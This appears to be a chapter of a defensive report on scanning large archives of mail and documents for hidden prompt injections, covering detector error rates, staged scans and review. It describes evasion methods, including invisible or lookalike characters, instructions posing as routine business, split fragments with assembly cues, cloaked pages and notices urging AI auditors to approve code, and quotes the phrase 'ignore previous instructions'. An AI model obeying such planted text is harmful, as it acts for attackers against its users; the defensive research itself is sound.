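The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each test used different attacks and different harmless text. Some of the rates apply to short passages, so an archive of long documents would produce more false alarms than the table shows.

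None of these tests was large enough to measure a false-positive rate near one in a million on ordinary stored text. Liu's 7,504 ordinary passages are the closest match to an archive. By the rule of three, even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false-positive rate as high as 0.04%, or 40,000 false alarms in the example archive.

How much recall would remain at a false-positive rate of one in a million is also unknown. PromptShield's detector lost half its recall when the rate was lowered from 1% to 0.05%, and one in a million is 500 times stricter than 0.05%.

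## Arranging the scan in stages

No published detector comes close to the low false-positive rate that a large archive requires, so a scan has to combine several checks. It usually runs a fast check on everything, passes the flagged items to slower checks that use more compute, and ends with human review. Google scanned the public web this way, as did Khodayari and colleagues. However, each step can miss an attack, which the later steps then never receive.

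### Extracting the text

The scan should start from everything an agent could read, which is more than a person sees. In an email, that includes the headers, the formatted and plain-text versions of the body, the attachments and any text inside images. In a document, it also includes comments, metadata and tracked changes.

About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places that a browser doesn't display. Many were in HTTP headers, which archives rarely keep. Of the 7,500 instructions outside headers, 2,892 (39%) were in comments, metadata or blocks of data meant for search engines. A scan that kept only the page's text would miss them. An agent that reads the same stripped text wouldn't see them either, but the organisation may later connect an agent that reads the source code.

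*CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of prompts hidden in PDFs, notes that a detector reading only the embedded text may miss an attack that appears in the rendered page. A detector that reads only the rendered page, through optical character recognition (OCR), may miss text buried in the file. A scan therefore needs to check both versions, although each adds false alarms. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one open-weight model caught 74% of attacks in its best single format and 88% when an alarm in any of three formats counted. But it wrongly flagged 35% of the clean pages in one of those formats, so the combined false-positive rate must be at least that high.

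The scan can't open some files, such as password-protected attachments. It should list these as unread, because counting them as clean would hide a gap that an attacker could use.

Small detectors read long items in windows, which could split an instruction in two. Chen and colleagues avoided this by overlapping the windows. Reading only the start of each item would miss far more. Chen and colleagues limited Markdown pages to 40,000 characters when they tested prompted models, and in an archive such a limit would leave the rest of any longer page unchecked.

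Harmless text around an attack can also cause a detector to miss it. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted instructions in legal contracts. An older detector, ProtectAI v1, recognised three of four bluntly worded instructions when given each one alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. Shorter windows would leave less harmless text around each instruction, but would give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

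### Normalising the text and removing duplicates

Normalising puts text into a standard form so that trivial changes don't hide a known phrase. Khodayari and colleagues decoded HTML codes, converted text to lower case, and removed punctuation and extra spaces before comparing instructions. These changes suit a phrase search, but a trained classifier should receive text in the form it was trained on.

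Newsletters use invisible characters as padding, but an attacker can also spell out a whole instruction in them. The software should therefore translate any that encode letters, record that they were there and keep the original text, rather than just delete the characters.

In 24.4% of Chen and colleagues' attacked pages, the injection shared no language with the rest of the page, usually because English instructions had been placed on a non-English page. A scan that skips non-English documents, or chooses a detector by each document's main language, would handle these pages badly.

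Removing exact duplicates saves work and loses nothing, as long as the software records where every copy is. Chen and colleagues removed about 5% of their 1.15 million candidate pages this way. A company's mail probably contains far more duplicates, since one announcement can sit in thousands of mailboxes. Near-duplicates should stay in at this point because the small difference between them may be the attack, such as a sentence added to a supplier's standard contract.

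### Multiplying likelihood ratios

A detector's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. It measures how many times more likely the detector is to flag an attack than a harmless item. With odds instead of percentages, the effect of an alarm is a single multiplication:

odds after the alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

The example archive has 800 hidden instructions among 100 million documents, so the odds that a document contains one are about 1 to 125,000 before any check. For half the alarms to be true, the scan must raise those odds to 1 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio (recall divided by false-positive rate) of 125,000. PromptShield's detector, with 65.3% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, has a ratio of 653.

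If a second check looks only at what the first one flagged, and the two make errors independently, their recalls, false-positive rates and likelihood ratios all multiply. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about deciding whether test attacks on an AI model succeeded. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeeded. A crude scorer with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate flags 45 of the successes and 285 failures, for a precision of 14%. A judge with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate then keeps 38 of those successes and about 29 of those failures, which raises precision to 57%. The likelihood ratios of the two checks, 3 and 8.5, multiply to 25.5.

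Two detectors are independent here if the harmless items that one wrongly flags are no more likely than other harmless items to be flagged by the other, and the attacks that one misses are no more likely than other attacks to be missed by the other. Two independent detectors as good as PromptShield's would have a combined ratio of about 426,000. Precision in the example archive would be 77%, but recall would drop to 43%. Running the same detector twice would flag the same items both times, so the ratio would still be 653.

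Real pairs of detectors fall in between. Noumi and colleagues warn that two differently worded prompts to one model may amount to a single slow detector. They recommend a second stage that uses another company's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. Changing the supplier may not be enough if both detectors were trained on the same public datasets. Those datasets contain few receipts or database exports, for example, so both detectors may mistake such text for attacks.

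Still, a pair of models from one company can work. Heimann and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each contract and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 check whatever Haiku flagged. Opus rejected all of Haiku's false alarms on clean contracts and none of the attacks Haiku had caught, so recall stayed at 90%. Running Opus on every contract cost 6.5 times as much as using the pair. Haiku alone also flagged 80% of the hard negatives, which were contracts containing a harmless instruction to AI reviewers, while the pair flagged none.

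This was a small test of whether the two models make the same mistakes, because Haiku had flagged only 1.67% of the clean contracts, about a dozen at most. A team can check its own pair by measuring the second detector's false-positive rate on harmless items that the first one flagged, rather than on harmless items in general.

### Two stages on 100 million pages

The first stage should miss as little as possible, because later stages check only what it passes on. A phrase search therefore makes a poor first stage, despite its very high likelihood ratio. The search of the public web wrongly matched about 9 harmless pages in a million, and Heimann and colleagues' five search patterns caught 22% of their planted attacks. A phrase list with both rates would have a likelihood ratio of about 25,000, higher than that of any detector discussed so far, but it would drop 622 of the 800 hidden instructions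 at the start. The list is more useful alongside a small classifier that checks every item. An item then goes to the next stage if it scores high enough or matches a phrase. In the example archive, the phrase matches add only about 900 false alarms.

In a two-stage example, Chen and colleagues' small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, reads all 100 million pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 reads the pages the classifier flags. The rates come from Chen and colleagues' results, and the costs use their prices for the classifier and for frontier models.

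| | Hidden instructions left | Harmless pages left | Precision | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 800 | 99,999,200 | 0.0008% | |
| After BrowseSafe-Guard (98% recall, 1.35% false positives) | 784 | 1,350,000 | 0.06% | $18,000 |
| After Opus 5.5 (80% recall, 4.03% false positives) | 627 | 54,400 | 1.1% | $26,000 to $244,000 |

The two stages together cost between $44,000 and $262,000, compared with $1.9 million to $18 million for running a frontier model on every page. Opus 5.5 alone would find only 13 more hidden instructions and would raise 4 million false alarms, far more than the two stages would.

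After both stages, 99 of every 100 alarms are still false. The stages' likelihood ratios, 73 and 20, multiply to about 1,440, and the product would have to be 87 times larger for half the alarms to be real. One person reading the 55,000 alarms at a minute each would need about half a year of full-time work.

A stricter threshold in the first stage helps a little. Chen and colleagues report a second setting for BrowseSafe-Guard with a false-positive rate of 0.83%, and the scores they give imply a recall of about 97%. The scan would then end with 33,400 false alarms instead of 54,400, but it would miss about five more hidden instructions.

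The example assumes that the two detectors make errors independently, and the result could be much worse if they don't. If Opus wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless pages that BrowseSafe-Guard had flagged, 405,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be 0.15%. A rate this high is plausible for some material, since Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security.

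Unfamiliar material could also lower recall. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several detectors, including a prompted language model, on a mixture of attacks unlike those the detectors were tuned for. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none caught more than 12.5% of the attacks.

### Using a language model as judge

A small classifier scores a window of text, but a language model can also be given the rest of the document, the sender, the date and a note on whether the passage is visible. It can use this context to identify passages that are out of place in their document, as Gemini did in Google's scan.

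The judge's error rates depend heavily on how the team words the question. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four prompts with the same Llama model on about 10,000 texts. One prompt caught 11% of the planted instructions with 1.4% false positives, and another caught 93% with 18.9%. The likelihood ratio is about 8 for the first prompt and 5 for the second, so the second catches far more attacks but is slightly worse for precision. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which covers software that looks for security flaws, warns that such judges are also sensitive to how much material they receive at once. A team should use labelled examples to choose the wording and the amount of context, then keep both fixed for the whole scan.

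Some items get no verdict because the model refuses, the call fails or the text is too long. Noumi and colleagues found that testing software often records such cases as negatives. If u₁ is the share of real attacks without a verdict and u₀ the share of harmless items, this mistake multiplies the likelihood ratio by:

(1 − u₁) ÷ (1 − u₀)

Claude Fable 5.1 refused on 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones, so the factor is 0.71 (0.58/0.82). The loss of recall is more serious, because the scan would record 42% of the attacks that reached the judge as clean. Refusals are weak evidence of an attack and should go to another model or to a person.

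*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes saving money by setting two thresholds on the cheap detector's scores and running the expensive model only on text that scores between them. In an archive, only the lower threshold is safe to use. Hidden instructions are so rare that even very high scores may be mostly false alarms, so the expensive model should check that text too.

The judge reads text that may contain instructions, so it can itself become a target. Noumi and colleagues advise passing it the text as clearly marked data, which reduces the risk without removing it.

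### Sorting and grouping the remaining alarms

A precision of 1% may be good enough for cleaning an archive. The 55,000 flagged pages are only 0.055% of the example archive, so an organisation could block its agents from all of them without anyone reading them. If people have to read the flagged pages, for instance before deleting any, the order in which they read them makes a large difference.

Akinrele and Gowda distinguish a detector's ability to rank attacks above harmless text from its ability to make yes-or-no decisions at a threshold. When the team's review budget is fixed, ranking is the ability that matters. The team multiplies each alarm's odds of being a real attack by the likelihood ratio of every further piece of evidence, sorts the alarms by the result, and reads from the top until the budget runs out.

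Checking for concealed text is useful for this purpose because the check doesn't depend on wording, so it may fail in different cases from a text classifier. Murray finds the smallest region of the page that contains a block of text, renders it as an image and runs OCR on it. Any words in the file that the OCR doesn't find are probably hidden. His tool raises an alarm only if the hidden words overlap with words that look like a prompt, so an article that openly quotes an attack passes even if it has unrelated hidden text elsewhere.

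If 62% of the real instructions are concealed, as in Unit 42's data, but only 5% of the false alarms are, concealment has a likelihood ratio of about 12. The 5% is a guess, and it would be too low for an archive full of marketing email. Under these assumptions, there would be about 3,100 concealed alarms, of which 390 would be real instructions, a precision of 12.5%. One person could read them all in 52 hours. In the same time, that person would find about 35 real instructions by reading a random selection of the 55,000 alarms. Discarding the visible alarms would still be a mistake, because they include 237 real instructions.

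A source's history is useful in the same way. A long record of ordinary correspondence makes an attack less likely, but it should only move an item down the list, not remove it, since criminals also take over trusted accounts. History is most useful once reviewers have confirmed an instruction. In Khodayari and colleagues' main count, affected websites averaged 34 pages with such instructions. Reviewers should therefore check everything else from that source and search for copies, even among items that earlier stages rejected. This can recover attacks that the scan missed.

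Grouping similar texts reduces how much reviewers have to read. Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, then grouped instructions whose words overlapped by more than 75%. Their 15,387 instructions fell into 363 groups, although 144 of these had only one member. False alarms repeat too, because a detector that flags one automated receipt will probably flag them all. If the 54,400 false alarms formed groups of ten on average, reviewers would have about 5,400 to read, one from each group.

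A wrong label on a group applies to every member, so grouping can hide attacks. Two messages may match except for an account number or a web address, which may be the only malicious part. Messages that overlap by 75% may also differ by an added instruction. The review screen should therefore show the words that differ within a group as well as one typical example.

### Why reviewers miss rare items

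People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the unsorted list from the two-stage scan, 1.1% of items contain hidden instructions. If its reviewers also missed 30%, they would confirm 439 of the 627 hidden instructions, and the recall of the whole scan would fall from 78% to 55%.

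Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during normal work, while six radiologists who later read all 100 mammograms in one session missed 12%, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

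Reading a flagged passage differs from searching an image because the software has already pointed to the suspicious words, but the effect also occurs with email. In a simulated office job where people each handled 300 messages, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that made people wait before answering, split the display into two parts or showed them where they hadn't looked. None of these remedies removed the low-prevalence effect. Having two people search gave mixed results and doubles the labour.

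Planting known targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the trials. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets help by making the target seem more common. In an archive scan, adding 100 planted attacks to every 1,000 alarms would raise the share of attacks from about 1% to about 10%, and reviewers would have 10% more to read. Sorting the list also helps, because attacks are then more common near the top.

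The planted attacks have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues' participants looked for both T and O, planting mostly one letter did little to help them find the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport security game found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see "ignore previous instructions" all day may still miss an email like EchoLeak's unless some of the planted attacks are also worded as ordinary office advice.

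## Attackers who write to avoid the scan

The recall figures so far come from attacks that were not revised to evade the detector being tested. An attacker who expects a scan can revise the text to get past it, which is called an adaptive attack. How much this weakens the scan depends on what the attacker changes, because phrase searches, trained classifiers and language models rely on different signs.

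### Altered characters and encodings

A phrase search misses an instruction whose characters have been altered. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on the scam page aimed at AI ad reviewers. The attacker put invisible characters between letters, swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones and encoded some of the instructions, in places twice. One script decoded its instruction only after the page had loaded and a delay had passed. Normalising the text undoes most changes to letters, but a scanner has to run the page to detect text that a script adds.

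Trained classifiers handle altered letters much better. Shire and Kim collected 405 attacks with digits in place of letters, lookalike letters or invisible characters. Their own three detectors caught 97% to 99% of them, but had seen the same alterations in training, so publicly released detectors give a fairer test. ProtectAI v2 caught 91% of the altered attacks, compared with 86% of the attacks in the main test, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 32%, compared with 37%. The alterations therefore seem to do little against a classifier, although they followed fixed recipes and nobody revised them after seeing a detector's output. A simple rule can also easily find a word that mixes two alphabets.

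### Plain wording

An attacker can also leave the letters unchanged but avoid the phrases that classifiers have learned to recognise. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors scored a harmless-sounding instruction embedded in a document on a scale from 0 to 1. ProtectAI v2 gave it 0.070 and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 gave it 0.005 and 0.003, so it would pass at almost any threshold.

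The detectors missed it for different reasons. Prompt Guard 2's score depended on how harmful the content sounded and hardly at all on whether the text gave an order. ProtectAI v2's score fell towards zero when coherent, harmless text surrounded an instruction, but rose when neutral padding of the same length did. That may be why an older version of ProtectAI recognised blunt instructions on their own but missed them inside contracts. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) found a similar effect in attacks broken into pieces. One detector caught all of them when blank filler separated the pieces, but missed 92.3% when the filler was literary prose.

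*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested detectors on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. One detector with a perfect F1 score on an earlier synthetic test caught none of these injections, for an F1 score of zero. Combined with another detector and a phrase search, it reached 73% recall and an F1 score of 0.815, which implies 22 attacks caught and 2 false alarms among the 20 harmless documents. Twenty documents are too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably, but a rate of 10% would mean 10 million false alarms in the example archive.

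### Instructions that look like ordinary business

The hardest attacks to detect look like text a reader would expect in the document. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) examined injections that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5. Coercive wording, such as a claimed system override, largely failed. The successful injections posed as normal content, such as payment instructions in a bill the user had asked the agent to read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a short note that got past ProtectAI's detector. It presented deleting a file as the company's procedure for rescheduling a meeting.

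Attackers can disguise hidden instructions as routine email. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 44% of the errors in a sample from one detector were missed attacks, many of which looked like ordinary meeting confirmations.

A better text classifier can't settle these cases, because the note about deleting files is routine if the company has that procedure and an attack if it doesn't. A scan would have to check the text against other information, such as the supplier's bank details on earlier invoices. This class of evasion is the most serious for a scan because the wording that detectors recognise most easily is wording that recent agents tend to ignore.

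### Text split across documents

In *Divide and Inject* (2026), Lee, Wei and colleagues split an instruction into two fragments, neither of which was enough on its own, and added a cue for the agent to find and combine them. A program ran the target agent and revised the fragments and cue based on the agent's behavior. With about 8,000 tokens of filler text, the attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models. Attacks from a similar program that kept the instruction whole and used no filler succeeded 32.8% of the time. Splitting also worked when the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs.

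These figures measure how often agents obeyed, not how often detectors missed the text. But a detector that reads one document at a time would get only one fragment, and comparing every pair of documents is impractical because 100 million documents form about 5 quadrillion pairs. A team could limit the comparison to documents from the same sender or conversation. The cue is the attack's weak point because it is still an order to a model. In the basic version, the fragments also share a label, so a reviewer who finds the cue can search the archive for the fragments.

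The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes a simpler version that scatters the pieces through the sections of a résumé. A judge that reads the whole résumé might catch it, while a classifier that reads short windows may not. Splitting seems rare so far, at 1.8% of the methods Unit 42 recorded for getting past AI safeguards.

### Other languages and images

About 89% of the attacked pages in Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe++ collection have an injection at least partly in English. Any English phrase list would miss the injections in the other 11%, which contain no English. Recall measured on English text is a poor guide to how well a scanner detects these injections. Shire and Kim's tests, for example, used only English.

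Detectors that read only text miss any text inside an image. Chen and colleagues also tested detectors on screenshots of their pages. Their own screenshot detector caught about 93% of the attacks, a figure inferred from its reported accuracy and 6% false-positive rate. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, caught about 25% from screenshots, compared with 72% to 95% from text versions of the same pages. It also raised fewer false alarms on screenshots, so part of the drop occurred because it flagged pages less readily.

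### Pages that change with the visitor

A website can recognise an AI agent and send it a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes three signs a site can use to recognise an agent: the name the visitor's software gives, its network address and whether it runs scripts.

To measure how common this is, Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites twice at nearly the same moment, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher. Under the fetcher's name, they received the same page on 74% of the sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Many alterations can be harmless, such as a version for software that doesn't run scripts. Text written only for agents was rare.

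How cloaking affects an archive depends on what software saved the page. If an ordinary browser saved it, the stored copy doesn't contain the hidden text, so an agent can read that copy safely. The agent is at risk if it follows a link to the live page, and scanning the archive can't prevent that. A count based on a web crawl misses cloaked instructions altogether.

### Text addressed to the scanning model

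An attacker can also address text to the language model that acts as judge. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured the effect on models that check code for abuse. Cloudflare runs scripts for its customers, and in March 2026 it found one with thousands of lines of notices assuring AI auditors that the code was safe. Its researchers then added similar notices to 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive and had seven models judge the scripts.

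Without notices, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%, because so many assurances were themselves suspicious. File size mattered more than the notices. The models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, where ordinary library code surrounded the harmful part.

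Cloudflare recommends stripping comments from code before a model reads it. A scan for hidden instructions can't do that, because comments are one of the places it has to search. But the scan has an advantage over a code auditor, because a judge that recognises a notice telling a model to approve a document has already detected the kind of instruction the scan is meant to find.

Some detectors test a text by checking whether it misleads a model, and these can fail too. Nasr and colleagues found attacks that passed a version of the secret-string test and still switched the model to the attacker's task, which it then performed with over 80% accuracy. Another detector, MELON, runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise what it has read, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Attacks beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and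 95% of the time when the attacker did, because the attacker could then write text that took effect only in the real run.

### Attackers who can keep trying

The strongest evidence against detectors comes from tests that give the attacker many attempts. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four were detectors placed in front of an agent in AgentDojo, the simulated assistant used in several earlier tests. One language model proposed new wordings, another scored the results, and the program built on the best of them. The attacker also received the detector's score and verdict for each attempt. An attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and made the agent carry out the harmful task. Success rates were above 90% against ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against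 PIGuard.

Human attackers did at least as well. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. Nobody told them which defences were in place, but they could watch the agent to see whether each attempt worked. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar search, called BrowseSafe-Adapt, that started from the injections in their collection. They gave it 1,024 tasks and up to 64 attempts at each task against each of seven agents. Depending on the agent, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks in their original wording and on 31% to 95% after revision. None of the agents was behind a detector, so the rise measures how easily revised text controls agents, not how well it avoids a scan.

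In a separate test, the researchers let their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, screen every page before one of the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read it:

| Attempts allowed per task | Attack success, no detector | Attack success, with BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original wording) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, which would look excellent in an ordinary test. Against revised attacks, it mostly slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 were on pages the detector had passed. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, for instance because the goal was to disrupt the user's task.

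BrowseSafe-Guard also flagged 6.9% of the clean pages in this test, which is far too many for a large archive. Raising the threshold to flag fewer clean pages would let more of the revised attacks through, so an attacker would probably have an easier time against a scan than against this agent.

### The case that detection cannot work

The case against relying on detection has four premises:

1. The same text can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, depending on facts that the text doesn't contain.
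2. A detector that reads only the text must therefore flag some harmless business mail or let some attacks through, and in a large archive it can afford to flag very little harmless mail.
3. A capable author can find wording that gets through and still controls the agent.
4. A single such text can be enough to cause the harm.

If all four are true, a scan can't protect an archive from a capable author, however well it performs on other attacks.

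Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails make the first premise hard to dispute. The second follows for any detector limited to the text. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about the successful attacks in their tests. Many of those attacks showed no clear harmful intent, so detectors couldn't flag them without many more false alarms. The second premise is weaker for a scan that can also check who sent a message and what that sender normally writes.

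EchoLeak is evidence from outside the laboratory for the third premise. The fourth premise holds for cleaning an archive, but it matters much less for measuring prevalence or tracing an incident.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept much of this argument. They call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, good for blocking unsophisticated attacks. This is their own judgement, not an official position of the three companies.

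### Are real attackers that capable?

One reply is that most attacks found so far are crude enough for a scan to find. Chen and colleagues labelled about 96% of their 38,675 attacked pages as explicit in wording, and only 17 as using an encoding to disguise the attack. Most of the attacks in Khodayari and colleagues' web scan came from a few dozen templates.

Both collections lack the attacks that detectors and phrase searches missed, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The attacks that detectors do flag are also becoming more varied. Chen and colleagues had seen 481 combinations of attack type, goal and position on the page by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026.

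Crude attacks also do less harm per item. In an invented example, an archive contains 790 crude instructions that each have a 2% chance of controlling an agent that reads them, and 10 carefully revised ones that each have an 80% chance. If an agent reads everything once, about 16 crude attacks and 8 revised ones succeed. A scan that catches 98% of the crude instructions and none of the revised ones has a recall of 97%, but it reduces successful attacks by only 65%, from about 24 to 8. That is still a large benefit, but the remaining 8 may be the most damaging, since someone who revises an attack that carefully probably has a more serious goal than getting a favorable summary.

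### Stored text cannot change

Another reply is that scanning an archive lets the defender respond to the attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker responded to a fixed defence. But an attacker whose email was delivered in 2024 had to guess what later detectors would look for, and the organisation can now scan the unchanged email with every detector built since.

Rescanning stored text with a better detector can find old examples of tricks that leave traces, such as a new encoding. It helps much less with an instruction that reads like ordinary business, because the text doesn't contain the fact that would expose it. Outside records may supply that fact, for instance if the company later learns that a supplier's account belonged to a criminal.

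The advantage also doesn't cover everything in an archive. An attacker with access to a shared document can revise it at any time, and new mail keeps arriving from authors who know the current detectors. The reply is strongest for old material that no agent has read yet.

### Writing without feedback

The last reply is that the attackers in these experiments had feedback that real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues' program had access to the detector's score, and BrowseSafe-Adapt received an explanation of each failure. An outsider who emails a company learns nothing about a scan that runs two years later. Attacks on the screened agent succeeded 1.4% of the time when each was tried only once, in its original wording.

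But attackers can test their attacks before using them. ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 are public downloads, so anyone can privately run drafts against them as often as they like. An attacker can also subscribe to a commercial assistant and test whether an email controls it. An organisation that scans with an unmodified public detector should assume that a capable attacker has already tested the attack against that detector.

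Attackers will find it harder to test their text against a private detector trained partly on the organisation's own mail. It is unclear how much harder, because none of the results above show how often text revised to beat one detector also beats another that the attacker has never seen. Liu's comparison is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that detectors have different weaknesses. But all three detectors in *Confidently Wrong* gave the same harmless-sounding instruction a score near zero, so an attacker who simply writes politely may get past several detectors without testing any of them.

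An author without feedback can also send many versions and hope that one gets through. If each of ten versions independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. But the scan will almost certainly catch at least one of the others, and reviewers can then find the version that passed by checking everything else from the same source. To avoid this, the author would have to send the versions from unrelated accounts, with no shared wording, links or payment details.

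## What spam and phishing filters show

For more than twenty years, email filters have dealt with rare, disguised attacks from senders who adapt to the filters. Some filters have far lower false-positive rates than prompt-injection detectors have had in published tests, but they achieve this largely by using information from outside the message text. Whether a scan for hidden instructions could do as well depends on how much of that information the archive holds.

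### A search of 372 million stored emails

The closest precedent for a retrospective scan is a study of email at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) searched 372 million emails that the laboratory's employees had sent and received over nearly four years, looking for targeted emails that lure an employee to a fake login page to steal a password. The laboratory knew of only seven such attacks that had succeeded, including an exercise run by a security firm. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have raised about 370,000 false alarms on these emails.

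The researchers had email headers, records of which emailed links employees had clicked, and records of logins from new internet addresses, but no message bodies. Headers alone were not enough, because harmless senders behave irregularly. About 40% of sender names appeared on only one email. Even among names with at least 100 emails, flagging every new address would have produced 1.3 million alerts.

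They narrowed the search in five steps:

1. They kept only emails with a link that somebody had clicked, which left about 2 million.
2. They measured how unfamiliar the linked site was, from the number of earlier visits by employees and the time since the first visit.
3. They measured how unfamiliar the sender was. If an attacker had borrowed a colleague's name, for example, that name would rarely have appeared with that address before. If an attacker had hijacked a colleague's account, the login would come from a city where the colleague had seldom or never logged in.
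4. They gave each click one point for every other click that it equalled or exceeded in suspicion on all the measures.
5. They sent the highest-scoring clicks to the security team, up to the number it was willing to read.

Suppose email A comes from an unknown sender and links to a site nobody has visited. Email B also comes from an unknown sender but links to a popular site, and email C comes from an old correspondent but links to an unvisited site. A gets a point for B and another for C because it is at least as suspicious as each of them in both sender and link, while B and C get none. Standard anomaly detection methods often give a high rank to an email that is unusual in only one way, or in a harmless way, such as linking to an exceptionally popular site. With a limit of ten alerts a day, ranking emails by these points found 17 of 19 known attack campaigns, while the best of three standard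 methods found 4. That method would have needed 91 alerts a day to find 17.

The software raised fewer than ten alerts a day on average. One analyst could check a month's worth in 15 minutes, because they could dismiss 98% of them in about two seconds each from the subject line, sender and link. Two of the 17 campaigns had stolen passwords without anyone at the laboratory noticing. This is good evidence that searching old mail can find successful attacks that everyone missed.

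The recall of 17 out of 19 is less certain than it looks because staff found 12 of the 19 campaigns only by reviewing alerts from other versions of the same software. The count therefore leaves out any attack that none of the versions would flag. Of the seven attacks the laboratory had recorded independently, the software caught six. It missed a fake page on the file-sharing service Dropbox, whose web address had a good reputation and whose encrypted traffic the laboratory could not see.

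*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) puts the precision of the alerts at 0.2%, or about 500 alerts for each real attack. Reading 500 alerts at two seconds each takes about 17 minutes. A reviewer who needs a minute to judge each suspicious passage in old documents would take more than eight hours to get through the same number.

### Forged requests from colleagues

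Cidon and colleagues studied a different attack, in which an outsider poses as an employee and asks a colleague for something, most often a bank transfer. About 60% of the attacks in their sample contained no link, only a plausible request. These resemble the hidden instructions that are hardest to find, which also read like ordinary business. Impersonation emails of this kind are rare, at fewer than one in 50,000 emails.

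The detector, which the security company Barracuda runs for its customers, checks each email in two stages. It first looks only at the header and flags any email that carries an employee's name but has a sender or reply address that the employee doesn't normally use. It then searches only the flagged emails for wording typical of earlier attacks, which is often urgent, and for links to obscure or newly registered sites.

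Cidon and colleagues tested it on emails from several hundred organisations. They trained it on half of a set of 200 million emails and used the other half for testing.

| | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header check alone | 1 in 6,300 emails | 11.7% | 100% |
| Header and content checks | 1 in 5.3 million emails | 98.2% | 96.9% |

The published precision implies about 37 false alarms in the 100 million test emails, or one in 2.7 million, so the rate in the table may be slightly too low. Both rates are more than a thousand times lower than the false-alarm rates at which researchers usually test prompt-injection detectors.

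The detector works because the header check removes all but one in 6,300 harmless emails before the software reads any of the text. The header check wrongly flagged about 15,900 harmless emails, and the content check also wrongly flagged about 37 of those, or 0.24%. Good prompt-injection detectors have similar false-positive rates. If the content check had wrongly flagged 0.24% of all the mail, it would have raised about 240,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would have been real.

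The header check is so effective because these attacks depend on someone outside the company using an employee's name, which software can detect. A hidden instruction doesn't have to impersonate anyone. The EchoLeak email, for example, only had to reach the mailbox and match an employee's question.

The recall figure is less reliable than the precision figure. Nobody could read 200 million emails, so Cidon and colleagues searched for ones that used an employee's name with a different address. They checked the results by hand, found 4,221 attacks and assumed the other emails were harmless. The 96.9% recall therefore covers only attacks that their search could find. The header check's perfect recall partly results from this method, because the check looks for much the same thing as the search.

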